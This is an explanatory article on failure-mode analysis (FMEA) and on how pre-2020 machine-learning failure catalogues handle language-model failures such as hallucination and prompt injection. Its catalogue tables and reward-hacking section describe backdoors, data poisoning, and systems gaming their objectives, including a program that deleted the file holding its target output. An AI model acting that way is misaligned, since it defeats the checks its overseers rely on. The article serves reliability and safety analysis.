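# How language models and AI agents exposed gaps in the machine-learning failure catalogues written before 2020

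## What a failure-mode catalogue is and how engineers use it

A failure-mode catalogue is a reusable list of the ways a kind of component can fail. Engineers consult one when they examine a new design, so that they do not have to think up every possible failure from scratch. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, lists 17 entries for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. Microsoft changed its company-wide software development process in response. The list has no separate entry for any of the five failures that now take up much of the work on language models and the agents built on them: hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or unsupported), prompt injection (text meant as data that a model obeys as an instruction), sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense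 of accuracy), tool misuse (a wrong or harmful action through other software) and multi-step error (a failure that builds up over a sequence of steps). The team had revised the list after consulting 23 outside partners, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the omissions. Either the older entries already covered these failures under broader names or the list had real gaps, and deciding between the two depends on what an entry in such a list is for.

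### Filling in one row

Engineers use these lists mainly in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through each function of a system and record how it can fail. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the method to the US military in 1949; Ford brought it into car-making in the 1970s, and hospitals and makers of medical products now use it too. The record is a table called the worksheet, with one row for each failure mode.

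Suppose a team is analyzing a car that reads traffic signs with a classifier, a model that assigns each camera image one label from a fixed set. The team first defines the classifier's function precisely enough to tell when the classifier has not performed it. They then describe the failure mode, which is the particular way it goes wrong, and identify its effect on the car and its cause. They also note any current control, meaning a measure that prevents the cause or catches the failure in time. Finally, they rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the cause arises. A higher detection rating means the current checks are more likely to miss the problem, and a 10 means they almost surely will.

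| Worksheet column | Entry for the traffic-sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Function | Give every traffic sign in view its correct label |
| Failure mode | Labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign |
| Effect | The car does not brake and enters the junction |
| Cause | Fog blurs the image, and the training images held few foggy scenes |
| Current control | Accuracy test before release, mostly on clear-weather images |
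| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection | 6 |
| Product | 9 × 4 × 6 = 216 |

The ratings in this row are illustrative, but real teams take theirs from tables with stated thresholds. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a clinical workflow that includes a learned model. On its scales, occurrence runs from under 0.01% of cases to over 5%, and the chance that a failure goes unnoticed runs from under one in 10,000 to over one in five. The first pass of its analysis ignores existing safeguards to avoid biasing the ratings. The sign row's detection rating of 6, by contrast, is based on an existing safeguard, the clear-weather test.

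### What happened to the product

The product of the three ratings is called the risk priority number. It ranges from 1 to 1,000, and teams have traditionally addressed the highest numbers first. Its weakness is that all three ratings count equally. In Barsalou's example, a threat to life with a good check in place (10 × 6 × 2) scores 120, the same as a defect that customers hardly notice and that nobody checks for (2 × 6 × 10).

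In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American industry body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three ratings with tables of "Action Priority" (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its three ratings and reads off a priority of high, medium or low. The tables give the most weight to severity and the least to detection. If the priority is high, the team must act or write down why the present controls are enough.

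By the matrix that Barsalou prints, the sign row comes out high. Suppose the engineers add foggy images to the release test, and the detection rating improves from 6 to 3. The product halves to 108, yet the priority stays high. If they also train the classifier on foggy scenes and occurrence falls from 4 to 3, the row drops to low. So the choice of scheme changes what a team does next. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 rows, 249 had a high priority and a product under 100, and a team that acted only from 100 upwards would have left them alone. (He picked that threshold for the study and advises against using one in practice.)

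SAE International, the American engineering society, added action priority to its own FMEA standard, *J1739*, in 2021, but according to Barsalou the standard still allows engineers to use the product instead. In a comment under Rowzee (2020), *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach*, an introduction sponsored by a training firm, Richard Harpster called the joint handbook's process "fundamentally flawed". Harpster, who sells FMEA software, also pointed out that FCA US, the maker of Chrysler cars, still preferred suppliers to follow the older manual. For machine-learning components, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because both methods only rank failure modes that someone has already listed.

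### Mode, cause and effect

A capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, can fail open, fail short or drift from its proper value, according to *Failure Mode*, a short guide to the term from the engineering association IEEE. These are three separate failure modes because each affects the circuit differently. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines the mode as the way a failure is observed, the cause as the process or defect that sets it off, and the effect as its consequences. It separates effects on the item itself, on the next level up and on the whole system. For the sign classifier, the effect on the item is a wrong label, the effect at the next level is that the planning software does not brake, and the effect on the whole system is that the car ends up in the junction.

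Whether something counts as a failure mode, a cause or an effect depends on the level of analysis. For an engineer examining the planning software, failing to brake is the mode and the wrong label is its cause. Rowzee describes a chain in which the mode is at the level under study, the effect one level above and the cause one below. Lists of AI failures often apply these distinctions less strictly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI, lists both hallucination and shortcut learning (a model's reliance on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer) as model failures, although shortcut learning reads more naturally as a cause of wrong outputs. The medical analysis separates modes from causes. It has one mode, a faulty prediction, with three causes: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. However, "faulty prediction" is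 too broad a mode to help a tester much.

A component can fail without the system failing. A car that mislabels a stop sign may still brake if its map marks the stop. The Department of Defense calls an item a "single failure point" only if its failure brings down the system because no backup or alternative procedure compensates for it.

A system can also fail when its classifier makes no error. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention a stop sign that the wind has knocked down. With no sign to misread, the classifier may label everything in view correctly, but the car still drives through without stopping. An analyst who lists only the classifier's errors will miss this failure.

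FMEA is also better suited to a machine with many parts that break separately than to a failure made of ten steps, each of which looked reasonable. The Department of Defense has analysts treat each failure as the only one in the system, then widen the analysis for failures that nobody can detect and for combinations that could be catastrophic. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) attributes the method's short causal chains to its aim of comprehensive coverage.

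### Where the catalogue comes in

Every other entry in a row depends on the failure mode. *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (2024) expresses this in set notation. An FMEA consists of a set of failure modes F = {f₁, f₂, …, fₙ}, and each mode f has an effect E(f), a cause C(f) and a measure M(C(f)) tied to that cause. A failure outside F therefore has no effect, cause or measure in the analysis.

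Analysts can fill F by reasoning from the function: write down what the component should do, then ask how it might not. Few teams rely on that alone. The Department of Defense requires them to check each output against seven typical conditions:

- it operates too early;
- it does not operate when it should;
- it operates intermittently;
- it does not stop when it should;
- the output is lost;
- the output is degraded;
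- anything else peculiar to the system.

*Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) offers engineers five types of functional failure for the same purpose. Car makers reuse whole worksheets. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), the German industry body's guide to the joint handbook, describes a "baseline" FMEA that holds a company's lessons from earlier products and is the starting point for analysing new ones. Microsoft recommends its later catalogue of agent failures to engineers designing a system and to security staff probing one before launch.

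For the sign classifier, the useful entry in the 2019 list is "common corruption", which covers fog, noise and changes in brightness. An analyst who reads it will ask what the classifier does in fog and add a row to the table. That row then leads to a test. The Department of Defense has teams use the FMEA to define special tests and inspection points, and SAE International describes how information passes from the design FMEA into validation planning. Without the entry, quite possibly nobody would write the row or order the foggy images for the test.

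The closest evidence on whether people notice what a catalogue leaves out comes from studies of fault trees, diagrams that start from one unwanted event and branch into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people different versions of a tree for a car that fails to start and found them "quite insensitive to what had been left out". When a branch is removed, people should move its probability to the branch marked "all other". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, start from the finding that people don't move all of it. They tested three explanations: that people judge by the causes that come to mind, that the branches are ambiguous, and that people assume a tree from a credible source is complete.

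The people in these experiments were estimating probabilities, not filling in a worksheet. An engineering team with the function in front of it and a catch-all entry on its checklist should do better. The experiments support only the claim that people tend to leave a failure mode out of the worksheet when the catalogue omits it.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

How much a team relies on a catalogue depends on the component. A classifier is easy to examine. It scores each label for an input and returns the one with the highest score. With 40 labels, it can misclassify a stop sign in 39 ways, and an analyst can go through them all. The team can measure the error rate by testing the classifier on images with known labels.

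A language model continues a passage of text by computing how probable each possible next fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. The assistant's input is a single stretch of text that may include the developer's instructions, the user's question and a document from elsewhere. Its output can be any text, so engineers have no fixed list of wrong outputs to go through. The function "answer the user's question" is also much vaguer than "label the sign correctly".

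An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model's output selects an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the cycle repeats until an output marks the task as finished. The action is usually a tool call, a structured request that names a piece of software and the values to pass to it, such as the file to delete. Because the software executes the requests the model writes, an email assistant can send a message that contains the model's mistakes.

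Engineers can infer fewer failure modes from the function of components like these, so they rely more on the prompts in a catalogue. The 1980 standard avoided this difficulty by excluding software.

### The coverage test

Whether an old entry already covered a newer failure cannot turn on resemblance alone, because a broad enough entry resembles everything. The coverage test is this reference's own device for the purpose and has no standing in any FMEA standard. It puts three questions to an entry and a failure:

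1. Would the entry lead an analyst to write the failure down?
2. Would it lead the analyst to state the failure's effects?
3. Would it lead the analyst to choose a control that works?

The entry "common corruption" produces the row for the stop sign in fog. It lists few effects beyond a drop in recognition accuracy, but anyone who knows the car can supply the rest. It also points to a control that should help, which is to train and test on corrupted images. If an analyst files the blown-down sign under the same entry, as an extreme case of a degraded scene, the row exists and the effect is right, since the car does not stop. But the control is useless, because no number of foggy training images will help the car recognize a sign that has blown down, though a map might help.

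Siva Kumar and colleagues declined to prescribe remedies in their 2019 list because, they argued, defences depend on the situation. The test still includes a question about controls because worksheets have a column for them, and teams will fill it in with or without guidance from the list. Hindsight is a larger danger when applying the test, since a reader who already knows about a failure can find it in almost any entry. For the first question, the analyst should therefore have only the entry and a description of the system, and should never have seen the failure happen.

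## What the catalogues listed by early 2020

The coverage test requires the old entries as they stood before language models came into wide use. How each team collected its entries also matters, because a team that reads research papers will find different failures from one that reads bug reports or works through a diagram.

### The list from Microsoft and Harvard

In two years, researchers had written more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning and many more on failures without an attacker, and engineers, lawyers and policymakers could not keep up. In response, Siva Kumar and colleagues drafted a first list in 2018, then worked with the 23 outside partners, Microsoft's own security and machine-learning teams, standards bodies and governments to see how people would use it. They noticed that software developers and lawyers kept equating the new failures with familiar attacks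 such as copying data off a server, so the 2019 text explains how the new failures differ from those of ordinary software.

Eleven of the 17 entries are intentional failures, which need an attacker, and six are unintentional. Three of the unintentional ones have examples from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error using a numerical reward for good results.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
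|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | | |
| Perturbation | An attacker subtly alters an input to get a chosen result | Noise makes a normal X-ray look abnormal to the model |
| Poisoning | An attacker contaminates the training data | Drug-dose predictions; the chatbot Tay |
| Model inversion | Careful queries recover private features behind the model | Faces of people in the training data |
| Membership inference | Queries show whether a record was in the training data | Hospital records |
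| Model stealing | Queries let an attacker rebuild the model | A credit-risk model |
| Reprogramming | A crafted query makes the model do another task | An image classifier counts squares |
| Physical adversarial example | An attacker makes a misleading object | Sunglasses that defeat face recognition |
| Malicious provider | The supplier of a model recovers the customer's training data | Faces and texts |
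| Supply-chain attack | An attacker tampers with a model that others download | Shared image-recognition models |
| Backdoor | An outside trainer hides a trigger in the model | A sticker turns a stop sign into a speed limit |
| Software dependencies | An attacker exploits an ordinary bug in supporting software | Corrupt input to an image-recognition system |
| **Unintentional** | | |
| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend | A collection of cases from games |
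| Side effects | The system damages its surroundings on the way to its goal | A robot knocks over a vase |
| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt to an unfamiliar environment | A simulated agent walks into lava that has moved |
| Natural adversarial example | The system misreads an unaltered input | Inputs that researchers found by searching for hard cases |
| Common corruption | Fog, noise, tilting or zooming defeats the system | Degraded photographs |
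| Incomplete testing | The team never tests in realistic conditions | A stop sign blown down by the wind |

For each intentional failure, the team noted whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker must know about the model, and whether the attack breaks access rules in the traditional sense. Seven of the 11 don't break access rules, so a security team that looks only for break-ins would miss them. Researchers copied the credit-risk model within ten minutes by sending it 1,150 legitimate queries. In another experiment, researchers contaminated 8% of the data for a model that predicts doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant, and changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients.

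The unintentional group is less coherent. Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as failures in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That describes the robot, which delivers its box after breaking the vase, but not a classifier that misreads a sign in fog, since its label is wrong. The six entries are alike in that none involves an attacker.

Microsoft built two documents around the list. One is a threat model, which engineers use to look for threats to a machine-learning system before they deploy it. The other is a "bug bar", which lists machine-learning vulnerabilities alongside ordinary software ones and rates each, for example as critical or important. Incident responders can then handle a poisoned model with much the same process they use for a faulty web server. The team also called the list a living document and promised to add failures as researchers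 discovered them.

The examples give a fair idea of which systems the team had in mind. Ten of the 17 entries include an example with images, four include one with text, four include one with tables of data such as survey answers, and three include one with reinforcement learning. Only one example clearly involves speech. Some entries have several examples, and the one for natural adversarial examples does not specify a type of system. Only two of the four text examples, a machine translator and Tay, involve a system that writes. The team took its examples from published research, so these counts reflect what researchers had studied by 2019, not necessarily what companies were running.

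### Research problems and guide words

Reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift were also among the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote its vase example word for word. Amodei and his co-authors wrote a research agenda for accidents, not a checklist, and sorted the problems by origin. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Distributional shift and unsafe exploration, in which a system does harm while trying things out, come from the learning process. The fifth problem, scalable oversight, is how to train a system when checking its results takes too much time or money to do often.

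The 2019 list has no entry for unsafe exploration or scalable oversight. The omission of scalable oversight looks more important in hindsight. A team that tests a classifier on labelled photographs has little reason to worry about oversight, because it can check thousands of answers with almost no effort, but a team whose system writes essays or gives advice has to worry about it all the time.

Another way to build a list is to generate it from prompts. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a method developed by chemical engineers, a team combines each parameter of a process, such as flow, with guide words like "no", "more", "less" and "other than". Oliver Zendel and colleagues adapted the method for computer vision in 2015 as *CV-HAZOP*. They divided the vision process into light sources, the medium light passes through, objects, the camera and the algorithm, then applied the guide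 words to the parameters of each. For the brightness of a light source, for instance, "more" suggests glare and "less" suggests a scene too dark to make out. The resulting checklist helps engineers judge whether a set of test images contains enough hard cases.

Like the seven typical conditions that the US Department of Defense has its analysts check, the method can identify failures before anyone has published an attack or suffered an accident. But analysts can apply the guide words only to parameters that someone has written down. An analyst could combine "more" and "less" with every property of a street scene without finding a failure specific to written text.

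### Faults that developers had already found

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) lists 92 types of fault that occur when people build neural networks. The team read 1,059 items in which developers discussed or fixed problems: 477 discussions on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and 271 issues and pull requests and 311 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. At least two team members labelled each item with its root cause. Only 149 items concerned deep learning specifically. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners supplied another 226 labelled passages, and the team grouped the combined 375 into the 92 types.

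The types fall into five top-level categories:

- the model, such as a network with too many layers;
- tensors and inputs, meaning arrays of numbers with the wrong shape or format;
- training, which includes bad data, poor settings and faulty tests;
- the use of graphics processors;
- calls to the programming framework.

Training is the largest category because the interviews contributed about four times as many training faults as the online material, which consisted of forum posts and code changes. The most frequent fault online was an array of the wrong shape, with 21 cases, while in the interviews it was missing preprocessing of the training data, with 22. Programmers probably ask about crashes on forums but put up with mediocre data. Without the interviews, the taxonomy would have lacked 27 of its 92 fault types. The team then surveyed 21 other developers, who had on average encountered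 about ten of the 15 categories in the questionnaire.

In FMEA terms, the taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues is mostly a list of causes, because they classified faults by root cause and not by effect. They mapped two classes from an earlier taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues to the same place in their own because the two differed only in whether the result was wrong or slow. An analyst could use the 92 types to fill in the cause column of an FMEA worksheet, but would need to find the failure modes elsewhere.

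The team's selection method also favoured problems with known solutions. They kept a Stack Overflow discussion only if the person asking had accepted an answer, and they searched for code changes whose descriptions mentioned a fix. If they could not find a problem's root cause, they marked it as unclear. This method would rarely include behaviour that developers had noticed but could neither explain nor fix. Such behaviour could still come up in the interviews, which opened with a general question about problems and bugs, but the follow-up questions were about training data, model structure, settings and hardware.

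The taxonomy has remained useful for its original purpose. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) still used it to sort faults from five collections.

### Seventy-eight risks around a diagram

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic machine-learning system into nine components, some of them processes and some collections of data, and examines what could go wrong at each. Gary McGraw, a software-security specialist, wrote it with three colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). BIML published it on 20 January 2020 and followed it with a separate analysis of language models in 2024.

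In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw (2021) gives the number of risks for each part of a machine-learning system. There are 13 for raw data, eight for assembling it, seven for the finished datasets, 11 for the learning algorithm and seven for evaluation. Inputs, the model and the inference algorithm (the part that runs the trained model) have five each, and outputs have seven. Another ten apply to the system as a whole, for a total of 78. The 2020 text prints 79 labelled risks because two under the inference algorithm share a number. More than a third of the risks concern data before any learning takes place, which fits the team's view that data matter most for security.

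McGraw and colleagues included risks other than attacks because they held that a fragile system cannot be secure. Their top ten risks include overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, and results that nobody can reproduce. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, rank first on their list, although they complained that these get so much attention that people forget every other risk.

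*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* suggests controls, unlike the catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues. For raw data, for instance, it recommends looking for loops in which a system's output returns as training material, as reportedly happened when Google Translate learned from its own translations. It gives such controls for eight of the nine components, but not for outputs or for the ten system-wide risks. General principles in the second half of the document, such as layering several defences, partly fill these gaps. Still, an analyst would find less specific help with what a model produces than with what goes into it.

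### Right answers from a fixed set

In most of these entries, an output is wrong when the model's label differs from the correct one, which a test can check. Perturbations, misleading sunglasses, backdoors and foggy photographs all cause an incorrect classification or identification. Humbatova and colleagues describe many of their faults by the accuracy a developer lost. McGraw and colleagues use a classifier to discuss how a system should fail. It fails by giving the wrong answer, such as calling a cat a tank, and they say it should give results only when confident that they are correct. This advice assumes that the confidence score is a good guide to correctness.

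Their own worked example fits the assumption poorly. They mapped the nine components onto Google's neural translation system, which produces sentences. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so the developers scored the system with BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality. Yet none of the seven output risks covers a translation that reads well but gets the meaning wrong. They call the one risk about mistaken outputs "miscategorization" and attribute the mistake to adversarial examples. The closest entry is an evaluation risk, that a language system's tests may count words and ignore structure. Addressing it would improve the test but wouldn't tell anyone what failure to look for.

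Tay is the clearest example of how the older catalogues handled open-ended text. Microsoft withdrew the chatbot, which learned from messages on Twitter, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Siva Kumar and colleagues classified the incident by its cause, as poisoning, because past conversations fed back into Tay's training and tainted later ones. McGraw and colleagues instead listed one of its effects, embarrassment for machine learning, under public perception. Neither catalogue has an entry for the failure mode itself, a chatbot that writes abusive text.

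An analyst who starts the worksheet with poisoning will filter the messages the chatbot learns from. This might well have helped with Tay, but it would not help with a chatbot that had picked up the same language from its original training data, with no attacker involved.

### Attackers who change inputs or data

McGraw and colleagues sort attacks into six types by whether the attacker manipulates the system or extracts information from it, and whether the target is the training data, the input or the model. The 11 intentional failures in the Microsoft and Harvard list fit these types fairly well. Input manipulation means finding an input that makes the system return the wrong output, such as a stop sign that it takes for a speed limit sign, spam that it lets through, or speech that it transcribes as different words.

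In reprogramming, the attacker changes the model's task as well as its answer. Researchers crafted queries that made an image classifier count squares. A classifier can return only its own labels, so the attacker must decide beforehand which label stands for which number. Siva Kumar and colleagues also repeat a hypothetical case from the same research, in which a spammer sends captchas (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors) to an online photo service and has its classifier solve them. They rate reprogramming as a threat to integrity and availability and note that the attacker needs no special privileges. In both cases the attacker sends the query. This alerts the analyst that strangers may use the system for their own purposes, a somewhat different risk from a stranger's text turning the system against its own user.

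McGraw and colleagues' list includes a system-wide risk drawn from traditional software security. Data can end up inside a command, or a command inside data, and mixing the two causes trouble. This general warning holds up very well, but the entry is only a few lines long, and the rest of it covers authentication and the handling of time and state at a system's public interface. It contains no machine-learning example and no suggested control.

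### Components that answer and systems that act

A classifier only returns a label, and other software decides what to do with it, such as whether a car brakes. Most of the 2019 and 2020 entries stop at the label, though McGraw and colleagues follow errors a little further. Under error propagation, they describe a classification that becomes an input to a larger decision and silently affects it, and they warn that testing the model alone will not reveal the consequences. They also list overconfidence, in which people treat a model's output as more reliable than it is.

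The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out for computer security in the 1970s, is to grant only the access a job requires, and only for as long as the job requires it. McGraw and colleagues apply it chiefly to the data. They say that the system should lose access to the training data once training is over, and that ordinary users should only be able to query the model. They do not discuss limiting what the model itself can do to other software, presumably because their generic system can only return an output.

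The reinforcement-learning entries are an exception because they describe actions that systems took. In the lava experiment, agents trained with two well-known learning methods reached their goal safely in training but failed to avoid the lava after researchers moved it slightly. Some cases of reward hacking involve no physical movement. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) cites two from a collection by the researcher Victoria Krakovna: a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted, and another that deleted the file containing the target output.

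The old lists included software that deletes files. However, the 2019 list's summaries of reward hacking and side effects are explicitly about reinforcement-learning systems, so an engineer whose component had learned mainly by imitating text could reasonably skip both. The list also defines reward hacking as a mismatch between the stated reward and the intended one. An analyst following that definition would examine the reward, but would have no reason to check whether the system should have had permission to delete anything.

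### Manheim's failures between agents

Manheim went beyond the single system, in a paper that first circulated in 2018. By "agent" he means anything that pursues a goal by optimizing a metric, be it a trading program, a pricing bot or a person. A multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that could have done well behaves in a way that damages its own outcome because of what others do. He lists five modes:

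- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are compatible, as when research groups spend so much effort competing for grants that the research suffers.
- Adversarial optimization: an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's picture of the world, for example by making trades that lure the victim into a bad purchase.
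- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent supplies false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the computer on which the victim runs, and alters its reward, its data or its output.

Accidental steering shows best why testing one component at a time can fail. In Manheim's simplest model, each agent i tries to raise a metric Mᵢ, which tracks its goal Gᵢ as long as the metric stays at or below a threshold a. Above a the relation reverses, so that a higher metric harms the goal. Agent i can raise the metric by αᵢ. Every αᵢ is smaller than a, but their sum is larger:

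αᵢ < a for every i, while Σαᵢ > a

If the threshold is 10 and three agents each add 4, any one or two of them are safe, but all three together reach 12 and they all lose. A worksheet that treats each agent as the only possible source of failure would have no row for this. In Manheim's simpler, real example, two bots on Amazon, each setting its price by a fixed rule, drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

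Failures involving several agents also need different remedies than failures in single systems do. Manheim discusses agents that settle for a good result instead of pursuing the best one. He thinks this can keep an agent from accidentally over-optimizing, but that it does not protect against exploitative opponents or failures that arise from interactions between agents.

Manheim called his list "conceptually complete" but limited it in three ways. His examples mostly involve two parties, or several that are individually harmless, and larger groups might fail in more specific ways. He left out factors that compound these failures, such as a crime-prediction system that sends police to a district and then learns from the extra crime they record there. He also excluded failures that do not directly involve over-optimizing a metric, such as learning unacceptable behavior from biased training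 data, which he regarded as more basic design faults. An agent that makes an honest mistake and passes it to the next agent would also be excluded on this basis.

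## Hallucination and the move from labels to free text, from 2018

Siva Kumar and colleagues drew the examples in their 2019 list from published research, which by then already included descriptions of hallucination. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) studied computer-written summaries that make claims missing from the source, and introduced a method that reduced the number of such summaries by 80% on a standard set of news text. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that Lee and colleagues used the term in 2018 for translation systems whose output changes drastically after a small change to the source sentence. An analyst who knew only this definition could reasonably have filed hallucination under the 2019 entries for perturbation or common corruption, since all three involve an altered input. Later work dropped that condition. Wang and Sennrich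 (2020) counted any translation detached from its source as a hallucination, and the 2019 list has no obvious entry for such translations when the input is unaltered.

### Objects that were not in the photograph

A captioning system writes a sentence about a photograph, so it falls somewhere between a classifier and a language model. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) checked captions from a range of these systems for 80 kinds of object. A program picked out the object words in each caption and counted an object as hallucinated if people had neither outlined it in the photograph nor mentioned it in their own captions. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the ordinary test set named at least one hallucinated object. Researchers still use this measure, for instance in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

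Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that captioning systems hallucinated mainly because they misread the image or relied too much on which words usually go together. To separate the two causes, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict each word from the preceding words alone. One system's caption mentioned a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although the photograph showed no fork. The image-only model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the words-only model ranked "fork" first. When they removed parts of one captioning system step by step, the versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to those of the words-only model.

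The usual quality scores did not reliably reveal hallucinated objects, because they mostly measure overlap with human captions. A caption that mentioned a bench that wasn't in the photograph got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while an accurate caption of the same photograph got 0.54.

### Summaries with unsupported details

Soon after the lists came out, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found much higher rates of hallucination in news summaries. They picked 500 BBC articles at random and had four systems write a one-sentence summary of each. Three trained annotators read these and the journalists' own summaries, 2,500 in all, and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words. By this strict rule, between 73.1% and 79.3%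 of each system's summaries contained a hallucination.

The team distinguished two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article named him only as a likely candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the article does not contain, such as a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Extrinsic hallucinations were more common, appearing in 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% for intrinsic ones.

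The journalists' summaries contained details unsupported by the article 76.9% of the time, about the same rate as the machines'. This means the systems had learned from examples in which such details were normal. Journalists add background that they know to be true, so an unsupported detail is not necessarily false. In a second round, annotators therefore checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google. Only 34.7% of the best system's summaries were faithful to the article or factually correct. That system had learned from a large body of general text, as language models do, before it learned from news summaries.

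### From next-word training to an invented fact

In the first stage of training, developers adjust a language model so that it gives a higher probability to the fragment that comes next at each point in an enormous collection of text. Albert Einstein's date of birth appears many times in that text, so the model learns to assign most of the probability to the right date after "Albert Einstein was born on".

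Other people's birthdays may have appeared in the training text only once, in an obituary, or never. The model has still learned from many other sentences that a date follows "was born on". It spreads the probability over many dates, the software picks one, and the sentence reads as fluently as the one about Einstein. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the date is right. The model then uses that date in computing the text that follows, so later sentences can build on the mistake. Rohrbach and colleagues saw something similar in image captions. When they barred a system from naming objects that weren't in the image, the words after the blocked one changed in 47.3% of cases.

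Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The same model wrongly answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". This error comes from the form of the input, not from missing knowledge, because the model receives the word in fragments such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spells the word first and counts correctly.

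### Writing as a yes-or-no judgment

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech set out to show that a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They linked writing to an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. In their imagined test, half the statements are valid and come from the training distribution, and half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be scored on this test. Its answer counts as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as "error" otherwise.

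The error rate in writing then has a lower bound:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of test statements the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

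The factor of two arises because the test is half valid statements and half false ones, so it averages the misjudgment rates for the two kinds, whereas the error rate in writing adds them. A false statement that passes the threshold gets more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so the false statements that pass take up at least as large a share of the output as they do of all false statements. A valid statement that falls below the threshold gets too little probability. If the model is well calibrated and false statements far outnumber valid ones, the missing probability goes mostly to false statements. Both kinds of misjudgment therefore add to the errors in writing.

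A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least about 19.5% of its answers must be wrong.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula because the model's output looks nothing like the training text, which makes δ large. Ordinary next-word training pushes δ towards zero. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning.

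### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to turn this into an estimate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. The people who appear only once in a sample indicate how many others the sample missed. Suppose a sample of ten birthday mentions contains Einstein six times, Marie Curie twice and two other people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so Turing's estimate of the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new is 2/10.

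Let N be the number of training examples and sr the share of them that concern a question answered only once. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method gives a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Take 100 million birthday mentions, of which 20 million concern people who appear once. Then sr is 20%, the second term takes off 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18.0% of its answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the estimate is tight.

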